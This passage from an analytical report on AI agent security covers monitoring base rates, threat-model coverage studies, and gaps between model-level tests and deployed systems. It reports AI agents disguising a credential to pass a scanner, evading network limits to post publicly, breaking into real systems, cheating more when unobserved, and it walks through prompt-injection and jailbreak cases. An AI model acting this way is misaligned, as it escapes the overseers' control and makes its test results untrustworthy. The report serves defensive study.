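If *a* is the share of interactions that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks detected, and *f* the share of harmless interactions flagged, the share of alerts that are real is:

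*ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

When attacks are very rare, lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than raising the detection rate. Catching every attack would add five real alerts, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove about 5,000 false ones.

The workload depends on how heavily the product is used. At 500 messages a day, the mail assistant would raise about five alerts a day, of which roughly one every three weeks would be real. An employee could check them all, but might stop reading carefully after a hundred false alarms. A product with a million interactions a day would need about 105 full-time reviewers if each alert took five minutes to check.

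The company can improve these figures by checking only interactions in which the model reads untrusted text and then requests a sensitive action. Suppose these include 20,000 of the harmless interactions and 90 of the 100 attacks. The other ten attacks only affect what the assistant tells an employee.

| | Check every interaction | Check only sensitive actions after untrusted text |
|---|---|---|
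| Harmless interactions checked | 999,900 | 20,000 |
| Attacks checked | 100 | 90 |
| False alerts | 9,999 | 200 |
| Real alerts | 95 | about 86 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 30% |

The company misses nine or ten attacks that it would otherwise have detected, but it has about 35 times fewer alerts to read. To get the same 30% while checking everything, the detector would need a false-alarm rate about 45 times lower.

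The gain would probably be smaller in practice. Interactions that include sensitive actions may look more suspicious to the detector than most, and if it wrongly flagged 3% of them, only about 12% of the alerts would be real. The mail assistant also needs a narrower definition of "sensitive", because nearly every task involves reading an outsider's email and sending a reply. The company could check only messages to someone other than the original sender, messages containing another customer's data, web requests outside its own site, and changes to records.

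A detector that misses 5% of attacks may be more useful as a monitor than as the kind of filter Willison dismisses. An attacker needs to get only one email past a filter, but a monitor may need to catch only one of the attacker's attempts. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, people needed about 12 attempts per success against the weakest model and about 200 against the strongest. A monitor with an independent 50% chance of detecting each attempt would detect at least one of 12 with a probability of 99.98%.

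This advantage disappears if nobody acts on the alert before an attempt succeeds. It also shrinks when attackers practise elsewhere, send each attempt from a new address, or find a wording the detector always misses.

### What monitors have caught

Much of the detailed public evidence comes from AI developers who monitor their own agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand's summary of a March 2026 OpenAI report, the company monitored tens of millions of trajectories (complete records of an agent's steps) from its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, many of them because of red-teaming. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which is for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

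The monitor raised fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 trajectories, few enough for people to investigate. OpenAI also says that it flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, and others they hadn't. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so the comparison can't reveal misbehaviour that both they and the monitor missed.

A later case gives more direct support for monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on its own for long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that existing evaluations hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access. According to details quoted in the newsletter thezvi, the model had instructions in one internal exercise to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it got around its network restrictions and posted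 them publicly. In another, the model disguised a credential to get it past a scanner that had blocked it.

OpenAI concluded that a sequence of steps can lead to something nobody would approve even when each step looks acceptable. It added monitoring that covers whole trajectories and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It also turned the failures into new evaluations before restoring limited access. OpenAI believes developers cannot anticipate every behaviour with a fixed set of evaluations, so they need to combine testing with monitoring and the ability to intervene.

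In a similar case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing a model's hacking skills when the model tried to reach the institute's own evaluation systems by running code on an outside service. A setup error had made the model's task impossible. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. AISI also uses a monitor to count attempts at cheating, and treats the count as a lower bound because the monitor may miss some.

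These cases show that watching a system can reveal failures its operators hadn't planned for. But in all of them, the operator had unusually good access to the system and security staff ready to respond, and no outsider was trying to hijack the agent. The cases don't show how many hostile emails a smaller company would catch with a monitor bought from a supplier.

### Harm before the alert

Monitoring's most obvious weakness is that it can come too late. In March, OpenAI's system checked actions after they had happened, though the company hoped faster checks would eventually let it act beforehand. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, objects that OpenAI's later report didn't explain why its earlier monitoring had caught an incident only after it happened.

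AISI faced this problem itself in 2026. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which agents with internet access exceeded the limits of their task by taking sustained action against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work.

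The damage from a repeated action is roughly its rate multiplied by the time until someone stops it. If a hijacked mail assistant sends 20 emails a minute and the company reacts after half an hour, it will have sent 600. Reacting in three minutes would reduce that to 60, and a limit of 20 emails an hour would reduce it to about ten even with the slower reaction. Neither measure helps if the first email contains the whole customer list.

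Supporters of monitoring can reply that some checks can run before the action. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that having a model inspect everything would slow the system down, which is another reason to reserve such inspection for risky cases. Customers wouldn't notice if the mail assistant held an unusual email for ten seconds while a second model read it. But a monitor used this way also acts as a filter, and an attacker needs to get past it only once.

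Actions that can't be undone are a harder problem. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who makes an assistant delete a customer's record instead of reading it, or send every customer an unauthorised discount code. The company can restore a deleted record from a backup, but it can't take back an email that customers have already read.

Designers can make some actions reversible, for example by holding outgoing mail for ten minutes or marking records as deleted for a month before removing them. For an action that remains serious and irreversible, such as disclosing a customer's medical details, monitoring can only help the company respond afterwards. The company would need to require a deterministic check or a person's approval beforehand, or leave the function out.

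### Private data in the logs

A log detailed enough to explain an attack is also worth stealing. Zhang and colleagues describe a travel assistant that books a flight correctly, but whose logging system creates a leak by saving the customer's card number and security code in plain text. Rao and colleagues report that people who run these systems have similar worries, and note that sharing activity logs that contain personal data may be illegal without consent.

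The company can remove sensitive details before it writes the log, restrict who can read it, and delete old entries. Zhang and colleagues would also track the share of sensitive fields that the system masks and who reads the logs. However, if masking turns every phone number into "[phone number]", an investigator can see that the assistant leaked a number but not whose it was. The company can reduce this problem by always replacing a given number with the same code and keeping the key elsewhere. Free-text emails are harder to mask because a customer may describe an illness without using any word that a program would flag as sensitive.

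### Events that nobody recorded

Part of Zhang and colleagues' objection to red-teaming, that it depends on foresight, also applies to monitoring. Monitoring is continuous, but somebody still has to decide what to record, usually with the help of a threat model. The paper's fourteen categories were also chosen in advance.

With monitoring, the company can use a broad log to answer questions that nobody had thought of when it was made, which is an advantage over testing, since a test that nobody ran leaves no evidence. If researchers publish a new attack in June, the company can search the spring's emails for it. This works only if the log kept the relevant text, which conflicts with masking and deleting it.

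Recording everything is also difficult. Participants in NIST's workshops described logs scattered across many systems, and staff using AI tools through personal accounts that their employer couldn't see. Even OpenAI, a leading developer, had gaps in its monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) examines how much of the company's agent activity its monitors covered. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that study's estimates as 99.2% for one kind of internal traffic but only about 75% to 94% for another.

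A company that rents its model sees even less, because it usually can't examine what happens inside it. Some harm also occurs outside the AI product. If the mail assistant passes on a fraudster's bank details in a summary, its logs show a normal summary, and the payment appears only in the accounting system.

Even a monitor that sees everything an agent writes may misread it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) finds that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

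A month without alerts may mean that nobody attacked the mail assistant or that the monitor missed the attacks. The company can get some idea of which by occasionally sending harmless imitation attacks and counting how many trigger an alert. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic. An audit of a few hundred random interactions can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate, but it will rarely include an attack that occurs once in 10,000 interactions.

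## How many of the real threats does a threat model catch?

The more of a system's real threats a threat model covers, the more a company can rely on it to direct tests and monitoring. Researchers usually call this coverage "recall" (the share of real threats that are reported), and they measure it alongside precision (the share of reported threats that are real). If a system has forty real threats and a team reports ten of them and nothing else, its precision is 100% and its recall is 25%.

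### Counting what nobody listed

A reviewer can measure precision by judging each reported threat. Measuring recall also requires knowing how many threats the team missed, and no real system comes with a complete list of threats. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, write that threat analysis lacks a "definition-of-done". Practitioners often waste time rechecking their material to make sure they haven't overlooked anything important.

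It is unclear what should count as one threat. For the mail assistant, "a stranger obtains customer data" could be one threat, or eight if each path that ends in a sent email or a fetched web address is counted separately.

Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake, and their solution can be applied to threats. Two teams analyse the system separately. Suppose the first finds *a* threats, the second finds *b*, and *c* of them appear on both lists. The second team found *c* of the first team's *a* threats, so its coverage is probably about *c*/*a*. If its *b* threats are that share of the total, then:

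total ≈ *ab*/*c*

If one team finds 20 threats and another finds 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. This assumes that the second team is equally likely to find a threat whether or not the first team found it. Teams that use the same checklist tend to miss the same threats, which makes their lists overlap more and the estimate too low.

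Most studies instead compare a threat model with a list from somewhere else. They use three main yardsticks, and each can make coverage look better or worse than it is:

| Yardstick | Coverage looks too high if | Coverage looks too low if |
|---|---|---|
| A reference model written by experts | The experts missed the same threats as the team | The experts left out real threats that the team found, or split one threat into several |
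| A published list of threats | The method's designers worked from the same list | The list includes threats that don't apply to the system |
| An application with known, planted flaws | A vague threat counts as finding a specific flaw | The flaws are coding mistakes that no design would show |

### Students using STRIDE

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) gives the most detailed figures for ordinary software. Over three years, the study covered 57 master's students using STRIDE, a checklist of six threat categories. In the first two years, ten teams analysed a newspaper publisher's online system, which had no security features yet. The teams had a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish at home.

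Two of the researchers went through a textbook catalogue of threats and judged which ones applied to the system. They counted an applicable threat as overlooked if a team's report gave no example of it.

The average team reported 26 threats, of which about 21 were correct, and missed about 39. Precision averaged 81% and recall 36%. Teams ranged from one that missed 2 of 55 threats to one that missed 52 of 60, and a typical team found about a quarter. Teams that spent more hours did not reliably find more correct threats.

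No single threat stood out as one the teams kept missing. Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the number of possibilities had overwhelmed the students. Yet the students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. A team's confidence in its threat model may therefore be a poor guide to how many threats the model covers.

In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system with logins and access controls. Their diagrams had 47 elements on average, compared with 14 before. Recall was 31%, and the teams found 0.5 correct threats per hour of searching, down from 1.8. The whole exercise took each team about 74 person-hours.

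The third-year teams also wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. At first, every team neglected how users would prove their identity, although the assignment explicitly asked about it. Afterwards, they called for hard-to-guess passwords, expiring sessions and monitoring of suspicious logins. The teams might have made some of these improvements on a second look without STRIDE, but the exercise was useful to them even though they still missed two-thirds of the threats.

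Professionals may do better than students, but studies of professionals provide little evidence about recall. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues observed two teams, seven automotive specialists in all, analysing a system that updates a vehicle's software through a phone. One team used ordinary STRIDE, and the other used a variant that starts with the most important assets. The second team found twice as many high-priority threats. With only two teams, the difference could come from the people as much as from the method.

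The result suggests a problem with using a single recall figure. Scandariato and colleagues gave every overlooked threat the same weight, so a team with 36% recall might have found nearly all the serious threats or hardly any.

Recall may also depend on whether a team checks each element of the diagram or each interaction between elements. An earlier experiment comparing the two methods found a significant difference in recall. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022), in which 45 students used one method or the other, found no significant difference in precision or productivity but didn't measure recall.

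### Experts who disagree

A different pair of experts might have produced a different reference model. In 2013, Miller, Appleby and colleagues had 39 security specialists independently assess the same realistic system (*Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis*). The specialists' judgements varied, but combining them produced a coherent consensus. A reference model from a large panel is therefore probably more reliable than one from a single expert, though it costs much more.

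Even a long reference list of threats can be incomplete. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* describes a test of three language models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models also suggested plausible threats that weren't on the list. If those threats were real, scoring strictly against the list would have counted correct answers as mistakes.

### Three AI methods and one real email system

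There is much less evidence on AI products. In the most relevant study, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (July 2026) worked with a small or medium-sized company near Hamburg. The company's system, which is rather like the mail assistant, reads customers' emails and PDF attachments, then writes market reports tailored to each customer. Its diagram has ten processes, three of which use language models, along with seven data stores, 27 data flows and two outside parties.

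The researchers searched the literature for methods that suit systems of this kind. They found 337 papers, narrowed them down to eight, and chose three methods, all published in 2024:

- **The AI-as-a-Service framework** groups what needs protection into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats for each group.
- **ADMIn** works through known attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
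- **ThreatFinderAI** is a software tool that adds AI-specific items, such as prompts, to the diagram and draws on outside catalogues, including MITRE's ATLAS.

They applied all three methods to the parts of the system that involve generative AI. (They counted four processes here, although their description of the system mentions three that use language models.) They then matched the results to OWASP's Top 10 for language model applications:

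| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Improper output handling | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
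| System prompt leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found |

ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI covered the same four of the nine categories that applied, and the AI-as-a-Service framework covered three of those four. Using all three methods would therefore have covered no more categories than using ADMIn or ThreatFinderAI alone.

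The fish-counting formula also fails here. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI found the same four categories, so the estimated total is 4 × 4 / 4 = 4. A company that relied on this estimate would conclude that it had found every category, when five more applied.

Excessive agency means giving a model more powers or independence than its task requires. A team that listed the system's sensitive actions and traced paths to them would probably have noticed the excess. The three methods did better on attacks involving inputs and data, which take a different kind of search to find.

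Supply chain threats, such as a compromised model or software library, are harder to find by tracing paths because an ordinary data flow diagram doesn't show where components came from. The outdated copy of FFmpeg that Microsoft's red team found is an example. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues want future methods to include third-party libraries and similar items in both the diagram and the threat catalogue.

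"Found" in the table is a fairly weak result. ADMIn counts as finding prompt injection because it marked all four processes as exposed, which doesn't establish how an attack would arrive or what it could achieve. "Missed" may sometimes be too harsh, because the researchers left a category blank when they weren't sure that a threat matched it. They also limited the analysis to the AI processes and the flows in and out of them, and named at most 11 of the 27 flows, so there may be threats spanning the whole system that the analysis could not have found.

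The study covers only one system, and the researchers applied the methods themselves, so the scores may not carry over to other products or teams. It also doesn't test newer methods such as MAESTRO, whose layers for agent frameworks and the wider ecosystem might have prompted questions about agency and suppliers.

Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and completed a survey. They rated ThreatFinderAI highest on all seven measures, including effort and the ability to reveal threats they would otherwise have missed. All three methods got their lowest scores for threats involving people's behaviour. One developer said of data leaking through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". The developers also wanted templates, short training sessions and a connection to their task-tracking system.

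None of the seven had applied the methods, so their effort ratings are guesses. The remark about data leaks is more informative. Developers can still learn something new from a threat model with poor coverage, since many teams would otherwise have no systematic analysis.

### Planted flaws

The third yardstick is the set of known flaws in applications that security teachers make vulnerable on purpose, for students to attack. These flaws certainly exist, which avoids some arguments about which threats are real. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, May 2026) used two of these applications to compare threat modelling tools. AzureGoat, a cloud application, had seven known flaws, and VulnBank, a pretend bank with an AI customer support service, had 63.

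One tool was Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies STRIDE to a data flow diagram. The other was ThreMoLIA, which the researchers built. It gives a language model, here OpenAI's GPT-5, the design documents and material from several threat catalogues, including catalogues of AI threats. Neither tool had access to the list of flaws. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one reported threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

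| Tool | AzureGoat (7 flaws) | VulnBank (63 flaws) | Total (70 flaws) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 4 | 35 | 39 |
| ThreMoLIA with the least documentation | 7 | 46 | 53 |
| ThreMoLIA with the best single setup for each application | 7 | 54 | 61 |
| ThreMoLIA with results from two VulnBank setups merged | 7 | 58 | 65 |

The headline comparison is 65 flaws (93%) against 39 (56%) for Microsoft's tool. But the 65 includes merged results from two setups that used extra project documentation, while Microsoft's tool ran once. The fairest comparison is probably 53 (76%) against 39, which is still a clear lead.

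Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in VulnBank's AI support service, and the best ThreMoLIA setups found all ten. Tools like Microsoft's derive threats from a fixed library, so they can't report a kind of threat that the library lacks. A company that used only this tool on the mail assistant might get a long, reasonable list that omits prompt injection. The AI flaws explain only part of the gap, because without them the totals are still 55 out of 60 for ThreMoLIA and 39 for Microsoft's tool.

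ThreMoLIA's lead calls for caution because its developers ran the comparison themselves and did not count false alarms. They argue that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw, because a threat model covers what could go wrong as well as what already has. This is reasonable, but if false alarms aren't counted, a tool can improve its score just by producing a longer list. A tool that listed every entry in every catalogue would cover nearly all the flaws, but the list would be too long for a busy team to use.

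The definition of "covered" also favours tools that report broad threats. A threat such as "An attacker manipulates the input to the support service" might cover several flaws, although each would need a separate fix. GPT-5 may also have learned about the applications in training. The researchers renamed both applications to reduce this risk, but the model might still recognise their designs.

Planted flaws are also mostly of well-known kinds, because they are meant to teach students about those kinds. That may explain why language models look much weaker in another comparison. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of human novices and experts on two systems that use biometric authentication. The tools performed poorly overall and were especially weak at finding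 expert-level threats.

Both results could be right if language models recall common flaws well but are worse at working out what is unusual about a particular system. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different tools and systems, and Mollaeefar and colleagues matched threats automatically by the similarity of their wording. Models newer than GPT-5 may also have narrowed the gap with experts.

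### Four months of logs in New York

A company ultimately cares whether a threat model prevents harm. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues came closest to measuring this in *The Battle for New York* (2018). They introduced threat modelling at New York City Cyber Command, which protects the city government's computer systems, and checked the logs 120 days later.

Twenty-five staff learned a method called Center of Gravity, which comes from military strategy. Each person identifies the asset their work most depends on, then what that asset needs to function, what could take those things away, and how to prevent it. After an hour of training, participants took an average of 37 minutes to produce a defence plan.

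The plans contained 147 protections. Participants judged that about a third were new and that slightly fewer improved on existing defences. The city had already adopted the rest. Two senior leaders judged 23 of the 25 threat descriptions accurate, and they rejected a fake entry that the researchers had planted.

The logs and vulnerability reports covered three of the new defences:

- **A second login step for 80 accounts.** It stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts.
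- **1,331 new sensors on computers that nobody had been monitoring.** They revealed 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical.
- **A 24-hour trial that rewarded outsiders for finding flaws.** Seventeen researchers took part and found three unknown vulnerabilities in a public web server.

These results show that staff had identified real weaknesses, which is better evidence of usefulness than a score against a list. They don't show what share of the weaknesses staff had identified, because the logs came only from the new defences and couldn't reveal an attack in a place that no plan had covered.

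The study also had no comparison group. The second login step was a standard recommendation, and the city might have adopted it anyway. Stevens and colleagues reply that the city already followed the relevant security standards but still hadn't added the step in that part of its network. The exercise apparently helped staff notice an obvious gap, and an AI product may have obvious gaps too.

Two of the three benefits came from monitoring and testing. Staff used the threat models to identify where they lacked visibility and where automated scans might not be enough. Sensors and outside researchers then found the actual attacks and flaws, so it is difficult to credit the result to threat modelling alone. The result does support using a threat model to decide where to look.

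### Designing, testing and monitoring with an incomplete list

Coverage in these studies ranges from about a third for students using STRIDE to 93% for a tool's best result on planted flaws, but the studies measure it too differently for an average to be meaningful. A company would be unwise to assume its threat model is nearly complete, especially if one team produced it with one method.

This weakens the case for settling security in the design, but less than one might expect, because removing one of the mail assistant's tools blocks every attack that needs it, including attacks nobody listed. Doubts about a threat model's coverage are therefore a reason to prefer protections that remove capabilities.

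A team can't remove powers it doesn't know about. If its diagram leaves out automatic image loading, the team won't notice that data can leave that way and won't block it. Missing a component or an outgoing data flow is therefore worse than missing one of several attacks on a component that the team has already restricted.

People who favour testing can reasonably object that tests based only on the threat model would share its gaps. A company could therefore show the threat model to only half of its red team. The other half's findings would also give a rough measure of the threat model's coverage. Suppose that half finds 20 vulnerabilities in the mail assistant, 14 of which the threat model had anticipated. The threat model then covers about 70% of what these testers can find, although with so few findings the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

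A threat model's low coverage is another reason to keep broad monitoring logs, but the model still helps with choosing alerts and finding blind spots, as it did in New York.

### An experiment that would settle more

A better experiment would start with perhaps ten AI products that companies were about to release. Several teams would analyse each product separately. Some would use STRIDE, some would trace paths, some would use an automated tool, and others would just discuss the design for the same number of hours. All would hand in their threat models before testing began.

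Red-teamers who hadn't seen the threat models would then attack the products, and the companies would record incidents for a year. Judges who didn't know which team had written which threat model would check how many of the demonstrated vulnerabilities and incidents each one had covered. An entry would count only if acting on it would have prevented the problem, so "attackers may manipulate the input" would not count for a leak through a web address.

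The judges would also record how serious each problem was, how many hours each team spent and how many of its threats were mistaken. This would show whether teams with long lists had found more of the important problems or had only given the company more to read. Comparison with the teams that used no formal method would show how much the methods add to ordinary discussion, which none of the studies above measured.

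The number of products sampled matters more than the number of flaws. With 70 independent flaws, a measured coverage of 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. But flaws in one product often share a cause, such as a missing permission check, so 70 flaws from two products provide less information than 70 from ten.

The experiment would still undercount rare disasters. A once-in-twenty-years failure would probably not happen within a year, so a team that correctly warned of it would score no better than a team that ignored it. For threats like that, researchers would still have to rely on a panel of experts, despite the disagreements Miller and colleagues found.

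## Do tests predict how the assembled system will fail?

The red-teamers in that experiment would attack complete products. Many published tests target a model on its own, and even a test of a complete product takes place outside the company's daily business. Either difference can make a test a poor predictor of later failures.

A company choosing a model for its mail assistant can draw on three kinds of evidence, which become available at different times:

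| What people examine | What they can learn | What they can't see | When they can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, in conversation | How readily it writes harmful text or falls for a trick | The effect of tools, data, memory and checks in code | As soon as the model exists, even before the assistant has a design |
| The assembled assistant in a test environment | Whether a trick leads to a harmful action | Anything that the test copy lacks | When a prototype works with its tools attached |
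| The deployed assistant | What happens in real correspondence | Attacks that nobody has tried yet, and failures that nobody noticed | At launch, or in a pilot |

### A careful model that leaks and a gullible one that can't

Suppose a tester asks a model, before it is connected to any other system, to give a customer's phone number to a stranger. The model refuses this and every other harmful request the tester can think of. The company then connects the model to its mailbox, its customer database and a tool that fetches web addresses. An email that appears to come from a courier asks the assistant to confirm a delivery by opening a tracking page, and to add the customer's phone number to the end of the page's address so that the driver can call. The request seems routine, so the model looks up the number and requests the page, which sends the number to the attacker's server.

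The harm came from where the tool call sent the data. A judge would not have marked any of the model's written answers as harmful, and the tester had tried the model without tools.

Another company uses a model that is easy to manipulate. In conversation, testers easily get it to reveal its instructions and promise them free goods. But the company uses it only to sort email. The model reads one message at a time and returns the name of one of five departments, and ordinary code rejects any other output. The model has no database, memory or web tool, so a hostile email can at worst be sent to the wrong department.

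A simple formula separates the two influences. If a hostile email reaches the model, the chance of a leak is roughly:

leak = *o* × *c*

Here *o* is the chance that the model obeys the email, and *c* is the chance that the resulting action gets past the checks in code and exposes something private. If the careful model obeys 1% of hostile emails and nothing blocks its tool calls, 1% of those emails cause a leak, while if the gullible model obeys 60% but has nothing private to expose, none do. A test of the model alone can't estimate *c*, and it can estimate *o* only if the model behaves the same way inside an agent.

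### The same attacks with and without an agent

In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. They drew 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a standard collection, and kept the 38 that the model refused when asked directly. A second model then disguised each request, revising its attempt after each response, for up to four rounds. It succeeded with 15 of the 38 requests, or 39%. Nine of the successful prompts used role play and six claimed authority.

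The researchers also built a sales analysis assistant for an online shop, made up of six agents with a memory, web search and a tool for running code. They recorded it answering four questions, which took 29 calls to the model, and saved the model's context at each call. They added the 15 successful prompts to these contexts. On average, the prompts worked 57% of the time as a user's message, 42% as a message from the model itself, and 40% as the output of a tool, which is how a stranger's email would reach the mail assistant's model.

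The success rate varied widely around the average, with 13% at one point in the assistant's work and 87% at another. With only 15 prompts, chance accounts for some of that spread, but probably not all.

The researchers then had the attacking model retry 15 of the 23 requests that had failed against the model alone. It had five rounds at each of the 29 points, with the full context. It succeeded in 46% of cases where the context ended in a tool call and in 37% of the others. A company that had tested only the model would have recorded all 15 requests as safe.

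The comparison doesn't isolate the agent's effect, because the attacker had four rounds per request against the model alone but five rounds at each of 29 points inside the agent. Some of the failed requests might also have succeeded on a second try against the model alone. The fall from 15 working prompts to a 57% success rate has a similar problem, because prompts that work once don't always work again. When Wicaksono and colleagues repeated the successful attacks from the agent experiment in identical contexts, the attacks lost 50% to 80% of their effectiveness. Rerunning both sets of attacks on the model alone would have shown how much of the difference came from the agent.

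The experiment also covers only one application and one older model, set to low reasoning effort. The researchers replayed recorded contexts, so no attack could set off a chain of real actions, and they scored harmful answers rather than stolen data. Their results are evidence that *o* depends on the setting, but they don't measure *c*.

Saban's comparison of browser and coding agents suggests the same is true of newer models, although it didn't repeat this design. A model's score can be too high or too low, so a company can't correct it by adding a fixed safety margin.

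### What testers mostly test

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that testers of generative AI concentrate on flaws in individual models and neglect how models, users and their surroundings interact. Red-teaming began in military planning as a way to challenge assumptions, and they think AI companies lose that benefit by testing only what is already built.

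One proposal divides red-teaming into micro-level red-teaming, which attacks the model, and macro-level red-teaming, which covers the whole life of the system from first idea to retirement. At the design stage, a macro-level team would ask how components might interact in unexpected ways and how someone could corrupt or intercept the data flowing between them. Threat modellers ask almost the same questions, so part of the proposal is effectively threat modelling.

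Majumdar and colleagues base their view of current practice on argument and other people's criticisms rather than a count of what red teams do. Microsoft's red team, for example, attacks whole products, and found the outdated video program that way. But a customer reading a model's published scores often sees only micro-level results.

A count of research papers gives some support to the complaint. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) screened 4,767 records on checking agents and similar systems, and classified the 262 papers that met its criteria. The largest group, 105 papers, evaluates behaviour. Only 14 deal mainly with whether a system stays acceptable over time, although an agent's memory, software and the work around it all change.

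They also describe five assumptions of component testing that agents break:

- The same test gives the same result each time. An agent may take different steps from the same starting point.
- Evidence about components, plus a limited set of tests of how they interact, supports a claim about the whole. Agents often fail in the coordination between models, memory, tools and people.
- Engineers can state exactly what counts as correct. "Escalate appropriately" depends on the situation.
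- Testers can hold the surroundings fixed. Real agents face changing data, outside services and human reactions.
- A system that was correct at release remains correct.

The mail assistant breaks the last assumption as soon as it saves its first note.

Mirto and colleagues counted papers rather than failures, and didn't grade the papers' quality. Their review is therefore better evidence that research on behaviour over time is scarce than that agents often fail between components. They still consider ordinary component tests necessary. If the code that checks recipients has a bug, testing that code alone is the easiest way to find it.

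### How a test copy differs from the real system

Testing the assembled assistant brings in the tools and the checks, but testers usually work on a copy, and small differences can matter:

| | In the test copy | In the real assistant | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The developer's own login, which can change any record | A login that can change only delivery addresses | Some successful attacks would fail in real use |
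| Data | Fifty invented customers with tidy records | Years of correspondence, with free-text notes | Testers miss instructions that return through an old note |
| Connected services | A dummy mail program that displays plain text | A mail program that loads images automatically | Testers miss data that leaves inside an image's address |

A threat model can help in building a test copy of the system because it lists the permissions, data stores and data flows that the copy has to reproduce, though anything missing from the list will probably be missing from the copy too.

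Two such differences occurred together in cybersecurity exercises that an outside partner built for Anthropic. According to their instructions, the Claude models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and in four cases they broke into real systems. As is standard in such exercises, the models also ran without the safeguards Anthropic applies to its released products.

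Anthropic later found that the missing cyber classifiers around Claude Fable 5, which screen for hacking, would have blocked all three incidents it had examined in depth. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding product would have stopped two of the three. In the formula, these safeguards act on *c*, while the exercises measured something close to *o*.

Anthropic's audits before release had not shown that the models could misbehave this badly. Anthropic had never run an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has since added one, but it expects that other gaps remain and calls building evaluations that represent real use an open research problem.

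### When the model suspects a test

A test copy may also look artificial to the model. Customers named "Test One" and "Test Two" are an obvious clue, and so is a hostile email much cruder than a real criminal would send. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, and then the results would be misleading even if the copy reproduced the permissions and data perfectly.

Before Claude Mythos 5.2's release, AISI tested a version of the model and found that in 96% of cases it considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Testers therefore can't assume that this model takes their scenarios for real work. But the figure comes from one test, and a model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it. The figure also needs a comparison with real use, because if the model wondered about evaluations in 90% of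 ordinary jobs too, the thought would hardly distinguish a test from work. The suspicion can also be false, since models in Anthropic's exercises repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation.

A better measure would connect a model's suspicion that it is being tested to what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a score that Anthropic derives from the model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, that activity linked awareness of a test to a particular choice by Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size of the effect, or of whether it makes the model look safer or more dangerous.

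Two experiments from November 2026 suggest that tests can predict failures in some cases but not in others. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told at the start of the prompt that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Telling Fable 5.1 the same thing lowered its rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

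Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared evaluations with real use at OpenAI. They looked at long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models they studied handled these decisions worse in evaluations than in comparable real work, so the evaluations understated their safety. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken belief about the evaluation's purpose.

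Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective or a false one changed its results substantially, in opposite directions. The results may depend on what the model infers about the testers' aims. That could explain why peralice's sentence had such an effect, since it mentioned behaviour as well as the benchmark.

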